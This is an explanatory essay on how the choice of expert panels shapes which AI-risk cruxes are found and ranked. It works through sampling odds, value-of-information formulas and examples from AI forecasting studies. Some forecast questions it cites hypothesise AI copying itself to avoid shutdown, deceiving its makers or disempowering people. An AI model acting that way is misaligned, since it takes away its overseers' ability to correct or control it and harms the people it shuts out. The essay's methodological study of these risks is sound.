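# How the choice of experts shapes which AI cruxes are found

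## What a crux is and how experts are asked for one

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting judgments from knowledgeable people, usually used when the data that would settle a question do not exist yet. Governments, companies and research institutes have used it since the mid-twentieth century to think about war, medicine, transport and new technology. It suits questions about the future of artificial intelligence because existing data cannot settle them. The people whose judgments a study collects are called its panel.

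Some researchers ask expert panels for cruxes as well as predictions. Cruxes are the uncertainties that matter most, those where learning the answer could change an expert's mind about the larger picture. Planners use them to decide what to watch and which futures to prepare for. But a list of cruxes comes from the particular experts who were asked, and other experts might have given different ones.

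### Cruxes, forecasts, risks and topics

A crux for one belief is a second belief such that changing your mind about the second would change your mind a lot about the first. This roughly follows the definition in *Crux*, an entry by Bensinger, Raemon and gjm on the discussion site LessWrong. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, uses school uniforms as its example. Someone thinks middle school students should wear uniforms because she believes they make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. If she learned that they didn't, she would no longer support uniforms, so her belief about class is her crux. A neighbour who favours uniforms because they save parents money would still favour them after seeing the same evidence. Cruxes therefore depend on the person as well as the subject, which causes most of the problems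 with expert panels.

The EA Forum, a site for people interested in effective altruism, gives an example of a crux about AI. Someone works on AI safety because they believe that transformative AI, meaning AI that profoundly changes society, will arrive within a few decades. If they stopped believing this, they would move to another cause.

Researchers need something more precise than this, with a date and a checkable answer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, cruxes are the near-term indicators, mostly with answers due by 2030, that participants expect to most change their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. One candidate was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The distant question that a crux helps forecasters answer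 is called the ultimate question. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), it was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a world population below 5,000. In the paper's climate example, knowing the average global temperature in 2040 would help a forecaster judge, but not settle, whether climate change will kill or displace more than two billion people by 2100.

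A forecast is a probability for one event, whereas a crux links two. Suppose a woman puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent and thinks it a coin toss whether a certain safety method will work by 2030. If success would take her down to 2 per cent and failure up to 18, the method is a strong crux for her. If she would stay at 10 either way, it is no crux at all, although her forecast about the method is the same 50 per cent. An event that would overturn her view but that she considers next to impossible makes a poor crux as well, since she does not expect to learn much by waiting for it. (Researchers call the expected size of the change the value of information.)

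Risks also differ from cruxes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts judge 24 AI risks by spreading 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Answers like these show how likely and how bad the experts think a harm is, but not what would change their minds. An expert can rate cyberattacks as very grave and expect no news about them to alter her wider view of AI. That view may depend entirely on a technical question that is not itself a harm, such as whether a safety test measures what its designers meant it to.

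A question can also attract attention without being a crux. McCaslin and colleagues point out that the popular questions on public forecasting websites are often ones that people find important in themselves, rather than as signs of something further off. An expert asked "what matters most in AI?" will probably name a topic, while "what would change your mind?" is harder to answer and gets a different kind of response.

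### From a panel to a set of scenarios

The work runs through five steps, and *Conditional Trees* documents the first four unusually well for AI.

The organisers first decide who counts as an expert and how to find them. McCaslin and colleagues, for example, interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with outstanding forecasting records. Anyone who does not meet the organisers' definition, or is beyond the reach of their contacts, cannot add cruxes to the list.

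The organisers then collect candidate cruxes, in this case through individual interviews of about an hour. Each interviewee gave a probability for the ultimate question, named plausible events that could come before its outcome, and estimated how much each event would change that probability. Staff turned the notes into 75 precisely worded questions, adjusting thresholds where an answer looked certain. Interviewees can name only events they have thought of, and staff bring their own judgments to the rewording.

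Seventy-five questions are too many to weigh carefully, so the third step is to filter and rank them. Eight superforecasters made snap judgments, spending about a minute on each question. Five colleagues who knew the worried experts' views well stood in for them and ranked their own favourites. Thirteen questions went on to a longer survey. The researchers told the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each question; the experts had less time and each answered three or six. This step can eliminate a crux that matters only to people who are not among the judges, even if nobody has argued against it.

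The fourth step combines individual rankings into one. McCaslin and colleagues took the median of the superforecasters' rankings, used ranked-choice voting for the stand-ins, and kept the two camps' results separate. If a study instead pooled the rankings of thirty economists and ten safety researchers, the economists would largely determine the order.

Last, someone chooses the scenario axes, which are the uncertainties whose opposite outcomes separate one scenario from another. Four yes-or-no questions yield sixteen combinations. McCaslin and colleagues put all sixteen to their superforecasters, but few planners want to write sixteen scenarios, so either a panel votes on which of the remaining cruxes the scenarios will be about, or the planning team decides.

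Researchers can also choose the panel after writing the statements it will rate. *Lessons Learned from a Two-Round Delphi-based Scenario Study* (Schmalz, Spinler and Ringbeck, 2020) describes a project on door-to-door air travel in Europe in 2035. The team reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts, drafted 51 statements about the future and cut them to 17. It then selected the panel that would rate each statement for probability, impact and desirability. Six of the 18 interviewees took part in the rating, so the people who helped propose the statements were mostly not the people who rated them. Thirteen of the interviewees were in Germany, the team's own country, and the team concedes that this and its use of personal networks may have biased the sample.

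### Whom researchers ask

AI safety researchers study how advanced systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, so they know the proposed routes to catastrophe in detail. A fair number presumably entered the field because those routes already worried them. Saeri and colleagues chose risk specialists over forecasters, reasoning that telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge generalists lack. They accepted that the specialists' probabilities might match real frequencies less closely than forecasters' would.

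Machine learning academics know how the systems work and what limits them. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, credit computer scientists with the benchmarks that track AI abilities over time, and economists with studying how a technology spreads through firms and affects growth, jobs and inequality. Someone can be an expert on AI abilities but an amateur on their economic effects, or the reverse.

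Government officials and policy researchers (mostly at think tanks) know what states can do and are likely to do. That knowledge is relevant to many AI questions, because the effect of a new capability depends partly on who regulates it and how soon.

Superforecasters are skilled at turning scattered evidence into probabilities, but they are not experts in any particular subject. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteer forecasters led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, the project grouped the most accurate 2 per cent from its first year into elite teams. They earned their reputation by forecasting geopolitical events, most of them less than a year or so away, and nobody knows how well their skill carries over to forecasts about 2100.

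These groups overlap. Peter Wildeford, a professional forecaster listed in Metaculus' *Pro Forecasters*, also co-founded an AI policy think tank. A machine learning professor who publishes on safety could be counted in either of two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI risk skeptics contained nine superforecasters and two subject specialists. So before a chart can compare "economists" with "policy experts", someone has to decide which group to put each person in.

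### Delphi studies, tournaments and surveys

A Delphi study surveys anonymous experts in several rounds, showing them the group's answers and letting them revise their own. Researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND devised the method in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) describe its classical form in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*. Panelists first suggest issues in their own words. They then rate the collected issues separately, with reasons, and see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers before keeping or changing their own. Two or three rounds are generally enough. Anonymity keeps panelists from deferring to a famous name. The open first round suits the search for cruxes, but not every Delphi has one. Saeri and colleagues, for example, ran three rounds in which the panel rated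 a ready-made list of risks. Khodyakov and colleagues also report an old complaint that Delphi results replicate poorly and depend on who the panelists are.

In a forecasting tournament, competitors assign probabilities to the possible answers to published questions, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting tournaments*, stress that the playing field is level because competitors are judged on accuracy, whatever their rank or reputation. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the contest that produced the first superforecasters, in which six teams answered hundreds of geopolitical questions. An American intelligence research agency sponsored it from 2011 to 2015. Scoring requires questions with indisputable answers, so tournaments tend to exclude anything that leaves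 no clear public evidence. Scoring also has to wait for the outcomes, so forecasts of extinction by 2100, which the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked for, will not be scored soon.

In a one-off expert survey, each respondent fills in a questionnaire once, without seeing the others' answers. This takes little of each expert's time, so researchers can reach many more experts than they could interview. But the organisers normally write the questions, so a crux they didn't think of can only come up in a free-text box. A survey can still test a crux that the researchers supply. Karger and colleagues asked respondents for economic forecasts, then asked for them again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. The more a respondent's answers differ, the more their view of the economy depends on AI. Some surveys run repeatedly. The Forecasting Research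 Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) presents a panel that answers new questions every month, and the organisers have used free-text replies from one month to write questions for the next.

### A two-by-two grid

The simplest way to turn cruxes into scenarios is to take two cruxes, give each two opposite outcomes, and combine the outcomes into four scenarios. For example, an employment ministry planning for 2040 might convene a panel of machine learning researchers whose top two cruxes are whether AI agents will be able to work for months without supervision and whether a few companies will keep the strongest models to themselves.

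| | A few companies control the strongest models | Anyone can download the strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents work unsupervised for months** | A handful of suppliers do much of the country's office work | Small firms automate on their own, and layoffs come without warning |
| **Agents need constant checking** | Large employers rent AI help for the staff they have | Workers bring their own tools, and jobs change more than they disappear |

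Each cell is a scenario, and for each one the ministry can ask what it would wish it had done beforehand. If it had convened labour economists instead, they might have taken capable agents more or less for granted and asked whether people who lose their jobs find new ones within a few years, and whether the gains go to wages or to shareholders. Those two questions also make a good grid, but with four different scenarios. The ministry would start monitoring AI companies if it used the first grid, but would more likely start with its retraining budget if it used the second.

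## How panel membership changes which cruxes appear and how they rank

The employment ministry's machine learning researchers could have missed the question about laid-off workers in two ways. Perhaps none of them raised it, which would be an omission. Or perhaps one of them raised it and considered it the biggest uncertainty, but the others gave it low marks and averaging the scores pushed it down to ninth, which would be an effect of weighting.

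Cruxes that score poorly on average need a different remedy from cruxes that never reached the list. Anyone who has the individual answers can find a crux that the average obscured, but reanalyzing those answers won't recover one that the panel was never asked about.

### When nobody raises the crux

Suppose that a share p of the relevant experts hold a certain crux and that the organisers interview n of them at random. Each interviewee lacks the crux with probability 1 − p, so all of them lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one person raises it is therefore:

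1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one expert in twenty holds a given crux, twelve interviews have a 46 per cent chance of revealing it. With twenty-four interviews, the number McCaslin and colleagues held, the chance is 71 per cent.

| Share of experts who hold the crux | 12 interviews | 24 interviews | 60 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 11% | 21% | 45% |
| 5 per cent | 46% | 71% | 95% |
| 20 per cent | 93% | over 99% | over 99% |

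So a couple of dozen interviews will find nearly everything that is common among the experts and will miss most of what is rare.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are correct only if everyone who holds the crux mentions it. An hour is short, and McCaslin's interviewees each picked only two to five events to examine closely. If only half the people who hold a crux would mention it, the effective p falls from 5 per cent to 2.5, and it takes 24 interviews instead of twelve to reach 46 per cent. The formula also requires independent draws, but people recruited by referral often know each other and may well think alike. If the 24 interviewees were eight trios of friends with identical cruxes, they would count as only eight interviews, and the chance would be 34 per cent even with p at 5 per cent.

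A bad sampling frame does more damage than either. The frame is the list or network from which the organisers recruit, and p is the share of people *in the frame* who hold the crux. If the frame excludes everyone who holds it, p is zero, and so is the chance of finding it, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, however large n is. Suppose one labour economist in ten holds a certain crux and no machine learning researcher does. Interviewing 24 economists would give a 92 per cent chance of finding it, and interviewing 12 people from each profession would give a 72 per cent chance. Interviewing only machine learning researchers would give no chance, however many were interviewed. Organisers who worry about missing a crux should therefore usually choose their next interviewee from a group they have not yet sampled.

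There is some evidence that a large crowd can miss ideas that a small group of specialists would raise. McCaslin and colleagues gathered 265 questions about AI from public forecasting websites, about 95 per cent of them from Metaculus and Manifold Markets. They then checked this set for 31 ideas about alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) that had come up in their own interviews. The public questions covered two of the ideas fully or mostly and twelve in part, mostly missed another twelve, and entirely missed five. They included a question about an AI malfunction that kills a hundred people or does a billion dollars of damage, but nothing like one interviewee's suggestion that the next generation of machine learning researchers might grow up with a culture friendly to alignment work.

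This evidence is weaker than it looks, because one team member did the matching by judgment. The users of those websites were also not trying to supply cruxes, while many interviewees said the interview led them to ideas they would not otherwise have had. The gap may therefore be due as much to how people were asked as to who they were. Still, hundreds of public questions covered most of the specialists' alignment ideas only partly or not at all, which casts doubt on the hope that a big enough crowd will think of everything.

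### How much a crux is worth to one person

Before anyone can average the raters' opinions of a crux, each opinion has to become a number. The method that the Forecasting Research Institute uses starts from three probabilities. P(U) is the person's probability that the ultimate question will turn out "yes". P(c) is their probability that the crux event will happen, and P(U|c) is what P(U) would become if it did. The probability if the event does *not* happen follows from those three:

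P(U|not c) = [P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)] ÷ [1 − P(c)]

In these terms the value of information (VOI), the expected size of the change, is:

VOI = P(c) × KL[P(U|c), P(U)] + P(not c) × KL[P(U|not c), P(U)]

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a yes-or-no question with new probability q and old probability p, it is:

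KL[q, p] = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues explain VOI in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as the improvement forecasters expect in their log score, an accuracy measure based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. They preferred logarithms to plain differences because many participants gave very low probabilities, and a move from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often means more than a move from 15 to 18 per cent.

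A person who is almost certain about U has little left to learn, so all their VOI figures are tiny. To put people on a common scale, the researchers divide VOI by the most that the person could gain from any question, which is what they would gain from learning the answer to U itself. That maximum is the entropy of U, a measure of how uncertain the person is at the start:

H(U) = −P(U) ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) ln(1 − P(U))

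Percent of maximum VOI = 100 × VOI ÷ H(U)

Both definitions match the technical appendix of McCaslin and colleagues, who describe the percentage as the share of a person's uncertainty about U that the answer removes in expectation, meaning on average over both possible answers. A particular answer can increase uncertainty. Someone whose probability of U rises from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent has learned a great deal but is now less sure what will happen.

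Dividing by the maximum also changes how much each person's opinion counts. A person at 25 per cent has about 71 times as much entropy to lose as a person at 0.1 per cent, so if a mixed panel averaged raw VOI, the worried members would almost entirely determine the ranking. Rosenberg and colleagues studied eleven people who were concerned about AI catastrophe and eleven who were skeptical. Among cruxes due to resolve by 2030, the concerned camp's best had a median raw VOI about 40 times that of the skeptics' best. Measured as a percentage of the maximum, the ratio was about two to one. The percentage is fairer to people with low forecasts, but it makes their scores depend heavily on very small probabilities, which are hard to judge.

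### One respondent out of eight

In the conditional trees study, one of the eight superforecasters who rated the questions decided which ranked first among those resolving by 2030. The top question was about "administrative disempowerment", a scenario in which AI systems keep a substantial number of people from their money, the vote, the internet, free movement, or certain housing or jobs. It scored 3.55 per cent of maximum VOI on average, and most of that came from this one person's rating.

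This respondent put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.1 per cent and the chance of the disempowerment event at 0.5 per cent. If the event happened, they would raise their extinction forecast a hundredfold, to 10 per cent. Multiplying 0.5 per cent by 10 per cent gives 0.05 per cent, so half of their forecast extinction risk was in scenarios where the event happened. If it did not happen, their forecast would fall to about 0.05 per cent.

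From these answers, the formulas give a divergence of 0.367 if the event happens and 0.00015 if it doesn't. Weighting these by 0.005 and 0.995 gives 0.00183 and 0.00015, which add up to a VOI of 0.00198. Dividing the VOI by the entropy of a 0.1 per cent forecast, 0.00791, gives 25 per cent of the maximum, the figure McCaslin and colleagues report.

Averaged over eight raters, that one score contributes about 3.1 of the 3.55 points. The other seven raters' scores average roughly 0.5. These seven thought the event much more likely than the respondent did, at 18 per cent on average, but three of them would not have changed their forecast at all and one would have lowered it. Without the respondent, the question would have ranked about fifth of the eight, assuming the other questions' averages stayed roughly the same.

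The score is also fragile. If the respondent had said that the event would take them to 1 per cent instead of 10, their percent of maximum would have been 0.9 instead of 25. Few people can have a firm sense of whether 1 or 10 per cent is right for an event they give a one-in-two-hundred chance. Two months earlier, in the round of snap judgments, the same person's answers to the same question, in the same wording, scored only 1.8 per cent. Their score on a question about extinction-level pathogens fell from 43 per cent in that round to 1.2 later, although the wording of that question had changed in between. Across all the questions for 2030, and the seven raters with answers from both rounds, the correlation between snap and considered VOI was 0.03, which is practically zero.

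McCaslin and colleagues checked for an error such as a misplaced decimal point and concluded that the answer was genuine. They argue for keeping it at full weight because a lone dissenter in a tiny sample may represent a real faction in the wider population. This is reasonable, but it makes the ranking depend on who happens to be on the panel, even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose that one superforecaster in twenty thinks as this person does. By the same formula as before, about a third of random panels of eight would include at least one of them, and the question would probably rank first. On the other two thirds of panels, it would rank somewhere in the middle.

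### Mean, median and standardised scores

A different average would have ranked a different question first. The table lists the four questions for 2030 with the highest means among the superforecasters, and two of the checks the researchers ran.

| Question | Mean percent of maximum VOI | Mean standardised score | Wins in resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting or movement | 3.55 | 0.13 | 83% |
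| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 1.68 | −0.04 | 59% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 1.37 | 0.57 | 75% |
| A costly incident reveals a deceptive AI | 0.98 | 0.23 | 64% |

A single rater's strong opinion can largely determine a crux's mean score. This is useful if the goal is to avoid missing cruxes, but in a panel of eight it can make one person's crux look like the group's. None of the differences between these means was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

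The median is the score of the person in the middle. For the disempowerment question it cannot have been above roughly 0.8 per cent, since three raters scored zero and the other four, excluding the outlier, had only about 3.3 points among them. Using the median protects a ranking against one odd answer, but it also means that even a large minority's scores can have little effect. In a group of eleven, the median would be zero if six people would learn nothing from a question, even if the other five regarded it as decisive.

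Zeros were common in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, which ranked questions by median VOI. The skeptics' median was zero for 17 of 37 questions. Yet most of the skeptics did have a strong crux of their own. When the researchers took each skeptic's most informative question, the typical score was 9.5 per cent of the maximum, while no question had a group median above 1.2 per cent. Part of that gap is luck, because a person's highest score out of dozens tends to be too high. The rest arises because the skeptics had different cruxes, so the group medians make it look as if they had hardly any.

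Selecting questions by their median score can exclude a crux that only one panel member considers important. McCaslin and colleagues used the superforecasters' medians to decide which questions would advance from the snap-judgment round. One question described AI systems killing more than a million people without any human intending it, followed by a global response that experts judged ineffective. Its mean in that round was 6.8 per cent, the highest of the later-dated questions for which the researchers compare the two rounds, because of one respondent. The question was dropped, most likely because the selection used medians. The researchers later put it into a supplementary survey, where its mean was 6.3 per cent, the highest that the superforecasters gave any question, again because of one strong opinion. Without that survey, readers would not have learned that anyone on the panel considered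 the question important.

Standardised scores (z-scores) correct for some raters giving higher numbers than others across the board. Each score is expressed as its distance from the rater's own average, in units of that rater's standard deviation. The outlier's 25 per cent then counts as far above that person's usual score and cannot dominate the total. On this measure, the disempowerment question drops to third among the 2030 questions, and the pathogen question comes first. The pathogen question had the broadest support, although no individual had scored it above 5.2 per cent.

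The drawback is that standardising discards how much each rater expects to learn. A rater whose three scores are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 per cent gets the same standardised scores as one whose scores are 1, 2 and 3 per cent, so someone who would learn almost nothing from any of the questions has as much influence on the ranking as someone who would learn a lot. This is how a question about heavy AI investment combined with poor safety indicators came top of the superforecasters' list on standardised scores, even though its mean raw score was only 0.54 per cent of the maximum. Standardised scores are most useful where raters saw different questions, as McCaslin's experts did, because a question could otherwise rank highly just by having generous raters.

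Both research teams also tested their rankings by resampling. They drew new panels at random from their existing participants, allowing repeats, and counted how often each question beat the others. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, this revealed a weakness in ranking by median. A question about technologies capable of causing human extinction had a median of zero among the concerned participants, yet in the resampled panels it did about as well as many questions that had ranked above it. Resampling is a good test of whether the order would hold with a slightly different mix of the same people, but it cannot add anyone new, so a crux that nobody on the original panel held will be missing from every resampled panel. It also cannot correct for how unusual a panelist is. About two thirds of the panels resampled from McCaslin's eight superforecasters would include the outlier, however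 rare such people are in general.

Which average to use therefore depends on what the planners need. If they are searching for uncertainties they may have overlooked, they should look at the mean and at each person's top crux, since a false lead only takes a little extra investigation. If they want to say what superforecasters or economists as a group consider important, the median is safer.

### Same forecast, different cruxes

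Organisers often seek a varied panel by choosing people whose forecasts differ. McCaslin's team, for example, looked for interviewees with high and low estimates of the risk and with long and short timelines for advanced AI. This helps, but two people can give the same forecast and have little else in common.

Suppose two experts both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent, and the chance that governments will agree on a system of inspections by 2030 at 50 per cent. One would raise her forecast to 19 per cent if the talks failed and lower it to 1 per cent if they succeeded. For her, the question is worth about 17 per cent of the maximum VOI, a very high score by the standards of either study. The other expects inspections to make no difference and would stay at 10 per cent either way, so the question scores zero for him. Because their forecasts match, an organiser who already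 had him on the panel might decide that she would add nothing, and the panel would then miss the inspections question.

His zero may mean that he divides up the subject differently and her question doesn't correspond to anything in his thinking, rather than that he considered her crux and dismissed it. The LessWrong post *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out that people who disagree often see the world differently. His cruxes may look just as irrelevant to her. A questionnaire built from one person's cruxes will then make the other look as if they have none.

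VOI concerns one person at a time. To find the questions that separate people, the Forecasting Research Institute uses the value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much two people's disagreement about the ultimate question should shrink once they know the answer to a crux. The disagreement D between two forecasts is the divergence taken in both directions and added together:

D = KL[a, b] + KL[b, a]

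VOD = D now − [w × D if c happens + (1 − w) × D if c does not happen]

Here a and b are the two people's forecasts, and w combines their probabilities for the crux event using the geometric mean of their odds. Learning the answer should bring their forecasts closer together if VOD is positive and move them further apart if it is negative. The two experts at 10 per cent have a negative VOD on inspections, because they agree completely today and will disagree whatever happens in 2030.

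Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a positive VOD with Alice and Bob. Alice is 99 per cent sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, will arrive, and she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60 per cent. Bob puts both chances at 1 per cent, but he agrees that *if* AGI arrives, the chance of catastrophe is 60 per cent. Using base-10 logarithms, as the published example does, their disagreement now is 1.281. If AGI arrives, it falls to zero because Bob adopts Alice's view. If AGI doesn't arrive, it grows to 1.530 because Bob becomes even less worried while Alice stays at 60 per cent. Their probabilities for AGI average 50 per cent, so the expected disagreement is half of 1.530, or 0.765. The VOD is the difference between 1.281 and 0.765, about 0.52, so they can expect their disagreement to shrink by about 40 per cent.

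Suppose the panel consists entirely of Alices. Each would stay at 60 per cent with or without AGI, so the question of whether AGI will arrive has a VOI of zero for every member. The panel would rank it last, although it is what Alice and Bob disagree about, and its VOI for Bob is about 41 per cent of the maximum. Adding more Alices or switching from the median to the mean would not raise the question's rank, which could rise only if the panel included someone like Bob.

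Something similar happened to the disempowerment question. In the snap-judgment round, its average among the superforecasters was only 0.26 per cent, fourth of the seven near-term questions that McCaslin and colleagues compare across the two rounds. It went through to the longer survey because it had the highest VOD of any near-term question, calculated between the superforecasters and the colleagues who stood in for the worried experts. The superforecasters then ranked it first, but without that second group to compare them with, they would probably never have had the chance.

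## How AI studies recruit their experts

Only panelists can raise a crux or push one up the ranking. Organisers of AI studies find panelists by writing to people who have published machine learning papers, inviting applications, asking colleagues and funders for names, or reserving places for several professions. Large studies often combine these methods, each of which leaves out fairly predictable groups of people.

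### Writing to conference authors

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey is the most recent with published results. In October 2025, AI Impacts' methods *FAQ* still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon".

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes how Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues chose experts for their 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2022 they wrote to a random half of the people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal and tried to reach every author. They collected about 21,800 names, found email addresses for 92 per cent of them, and got 2,778 responses.

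The advantage of this route is that nobody has to judge who is an expert. Anyone who published at one of the six venues in the right year is eligible, so readers know which population the answers are meant to describe. It also reaches people with no special interest in the future of AI. In 2023, only 10.3 per cent of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

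Recruiting experts through machine learning conferences misses economists, lawyers and regulators, unless they co-write machine learning papers. It also misses engineers whose employers keep their work secret, and safety researchers who post their work online instead of submitting it to conferences. Adding more venues from the same discipline doesn't help much. In 2023, the 58 per cent of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample.

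### Open applications and referrals

An open call can reach people the researchers would not have thought to invite, but only those who care enough to answer it. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites anyone to fill in an online survey and skip any question they like. Participants in the previous year's round mostly expected human-level AI fairly soon. This is unsurprising, because the organisers are known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly become more capable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as a way to track something like that worldview.

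These volunteers forecast fairly well. Their median forecasts for 2025 were about right on AI benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI. But a panel can forecast well and still supply a narrow set of cruxes. Someone who considers AI a minor technology has little reason to take such a survey, and that person's cruxes would probably have differed most from everyone else's.

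Referral also tends to bring in like-minded people. A foundation that funds work on AI risk is a tempting source of names because it will know many of the specialists, but it will know best the ones whose work it chose to fund.

The organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, tried to correct for this. They asked respondents to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Respondents suggested 172 additional people. This is a simple and sensible precaution, though people can only name opponents they have heard of. Those recommended also had to qualify under one of the panel's other categories or have more than 1,000 academic citations (300 for students and recent graduates), which would have excluded, for example,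 a trade union official with a good question about layoffs.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022, and participants last changed their forecasts a month before ChatGPT's release. The tournament covered threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. The 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made their own forecasts and then argued about them in teams, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive reasoning.

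The organisers looked for experts by contacting university departments, company laboratories and groups working on existential risk, advertising on blogs and Twitter, and asking their professional networks to pass the invitation on. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that about 500 people applied. Two analysts judged the applicants' expertise from their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The organisers chose 32 specialists in AI, 12 each in biological and nuclear risk, 9 in climate and 15 in long-run risk generally, so that the mix of experts would roughly match the mix of questions.

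About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI catastrophe one of the world's most important problems. In the previous year, 44 per cent of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11 per cent of the superforecasters.

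The two groups' forecasts were far apart. The table gives the medians that Hadshar published with the institute. A catastrophe means that AI kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction again means a population below 5,000.

| Event | Superforecasters (88) | AI experts (30 for catastrophe, 29 for extinction) |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
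| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

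The superforecasters and AI experts also disagreed about how dangerous very capable AI would be if it arrived. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence existed by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1 per cent and the AI experts' was 6 per cent. Without that assumption, the same superforecasters had put AI extinction at 0.225 per cent and the AI experts at 2 per cent, so the assumption only narrowed the ratio between the groups from about nine to six. (The wording of the two questions differed slightly.) Much of the remaining argument was about what such a system could or would do. Some participants doubted that AI could reach the millions of people who live in remote places, or would bother to. Others replied that there were many possible routes to extinction and that AI might need to succeed only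 once. An organiser who looked for cruxes only in AI timelines would have missed most of this disagreement.

### How much of the gap comes from recruitment

The objection to the tournament's expert panel is that people worried about AI were more likely to end up on it. People who find the arguments for AI catastrophe convincing are more likely to take a job studying it, read the blogs where the organisers advertised, and give up four months for a tournament on the subject. If so, the 3 per cent may reflect who applied more than what knowledge of AI leads people to believe.

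Technical knowledge of AI was probably not the main thing that raised the experts' forecasts, since experts in other subjects also gave high ones. Grace and colleagues quote the tournament's median forecasts of extinction caused by AI for each type of expert. Nuclear and biological specialists gave 2 per cent, which is five times the superforecasters' figure and not far below the AI experts' own. Specialists in long-run risk in general gave the highest median, 4.75 per cent. Recruitment may have raised the forecasts, or people who study catastrophes for a living may come to think them likelier, perhaps with good reason. The groups are small, though, and their confidence intervals overlap.

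By a rough calculation, recruitment could account for nearly all of the gap between the AI experts' median forecast and the superforecasters', or almost none of it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI experts' median ran from 0.49 to 10 per cent. For an interval computed by resampling 29 forecasts, the lower end falls at about the tenth lowest forecast. Suppose that 12 of the 29 AI experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, in line with the share among all the experts, and that they gave the 12 highest forecasts. Without them, the median would be the ninth lowest of the original forecasts, which is about half a per cent or less and close to the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. If the attendees' forecasts were instead typical of the group, removing them would leave the median at about 3 per cent. Comparing the forecasts of attendees and non-attendees would narrow this range.

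The best counterevidence comes from the AI Impacts surveys, whose invitations did not depend on interest in AI risk. In 2023, respondents gave median probabilities of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording, that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was also 5 per cent among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of advanced AI. These questions are broader than the tournament's, since people can lose power without dying out, and not every version had a deadline. Respondents also spent a median of only about 16 minutes on the whole survey. Even so, the tournament's AI experts do not look unusually worried compared with ordinary machine learning researchers.

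The superforecasters were a selected group too. They earned their reputation on short-range questions, where expecting no dramatic change is often right. Hadshar adds that they are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another a lot. Accuracy has not settled which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

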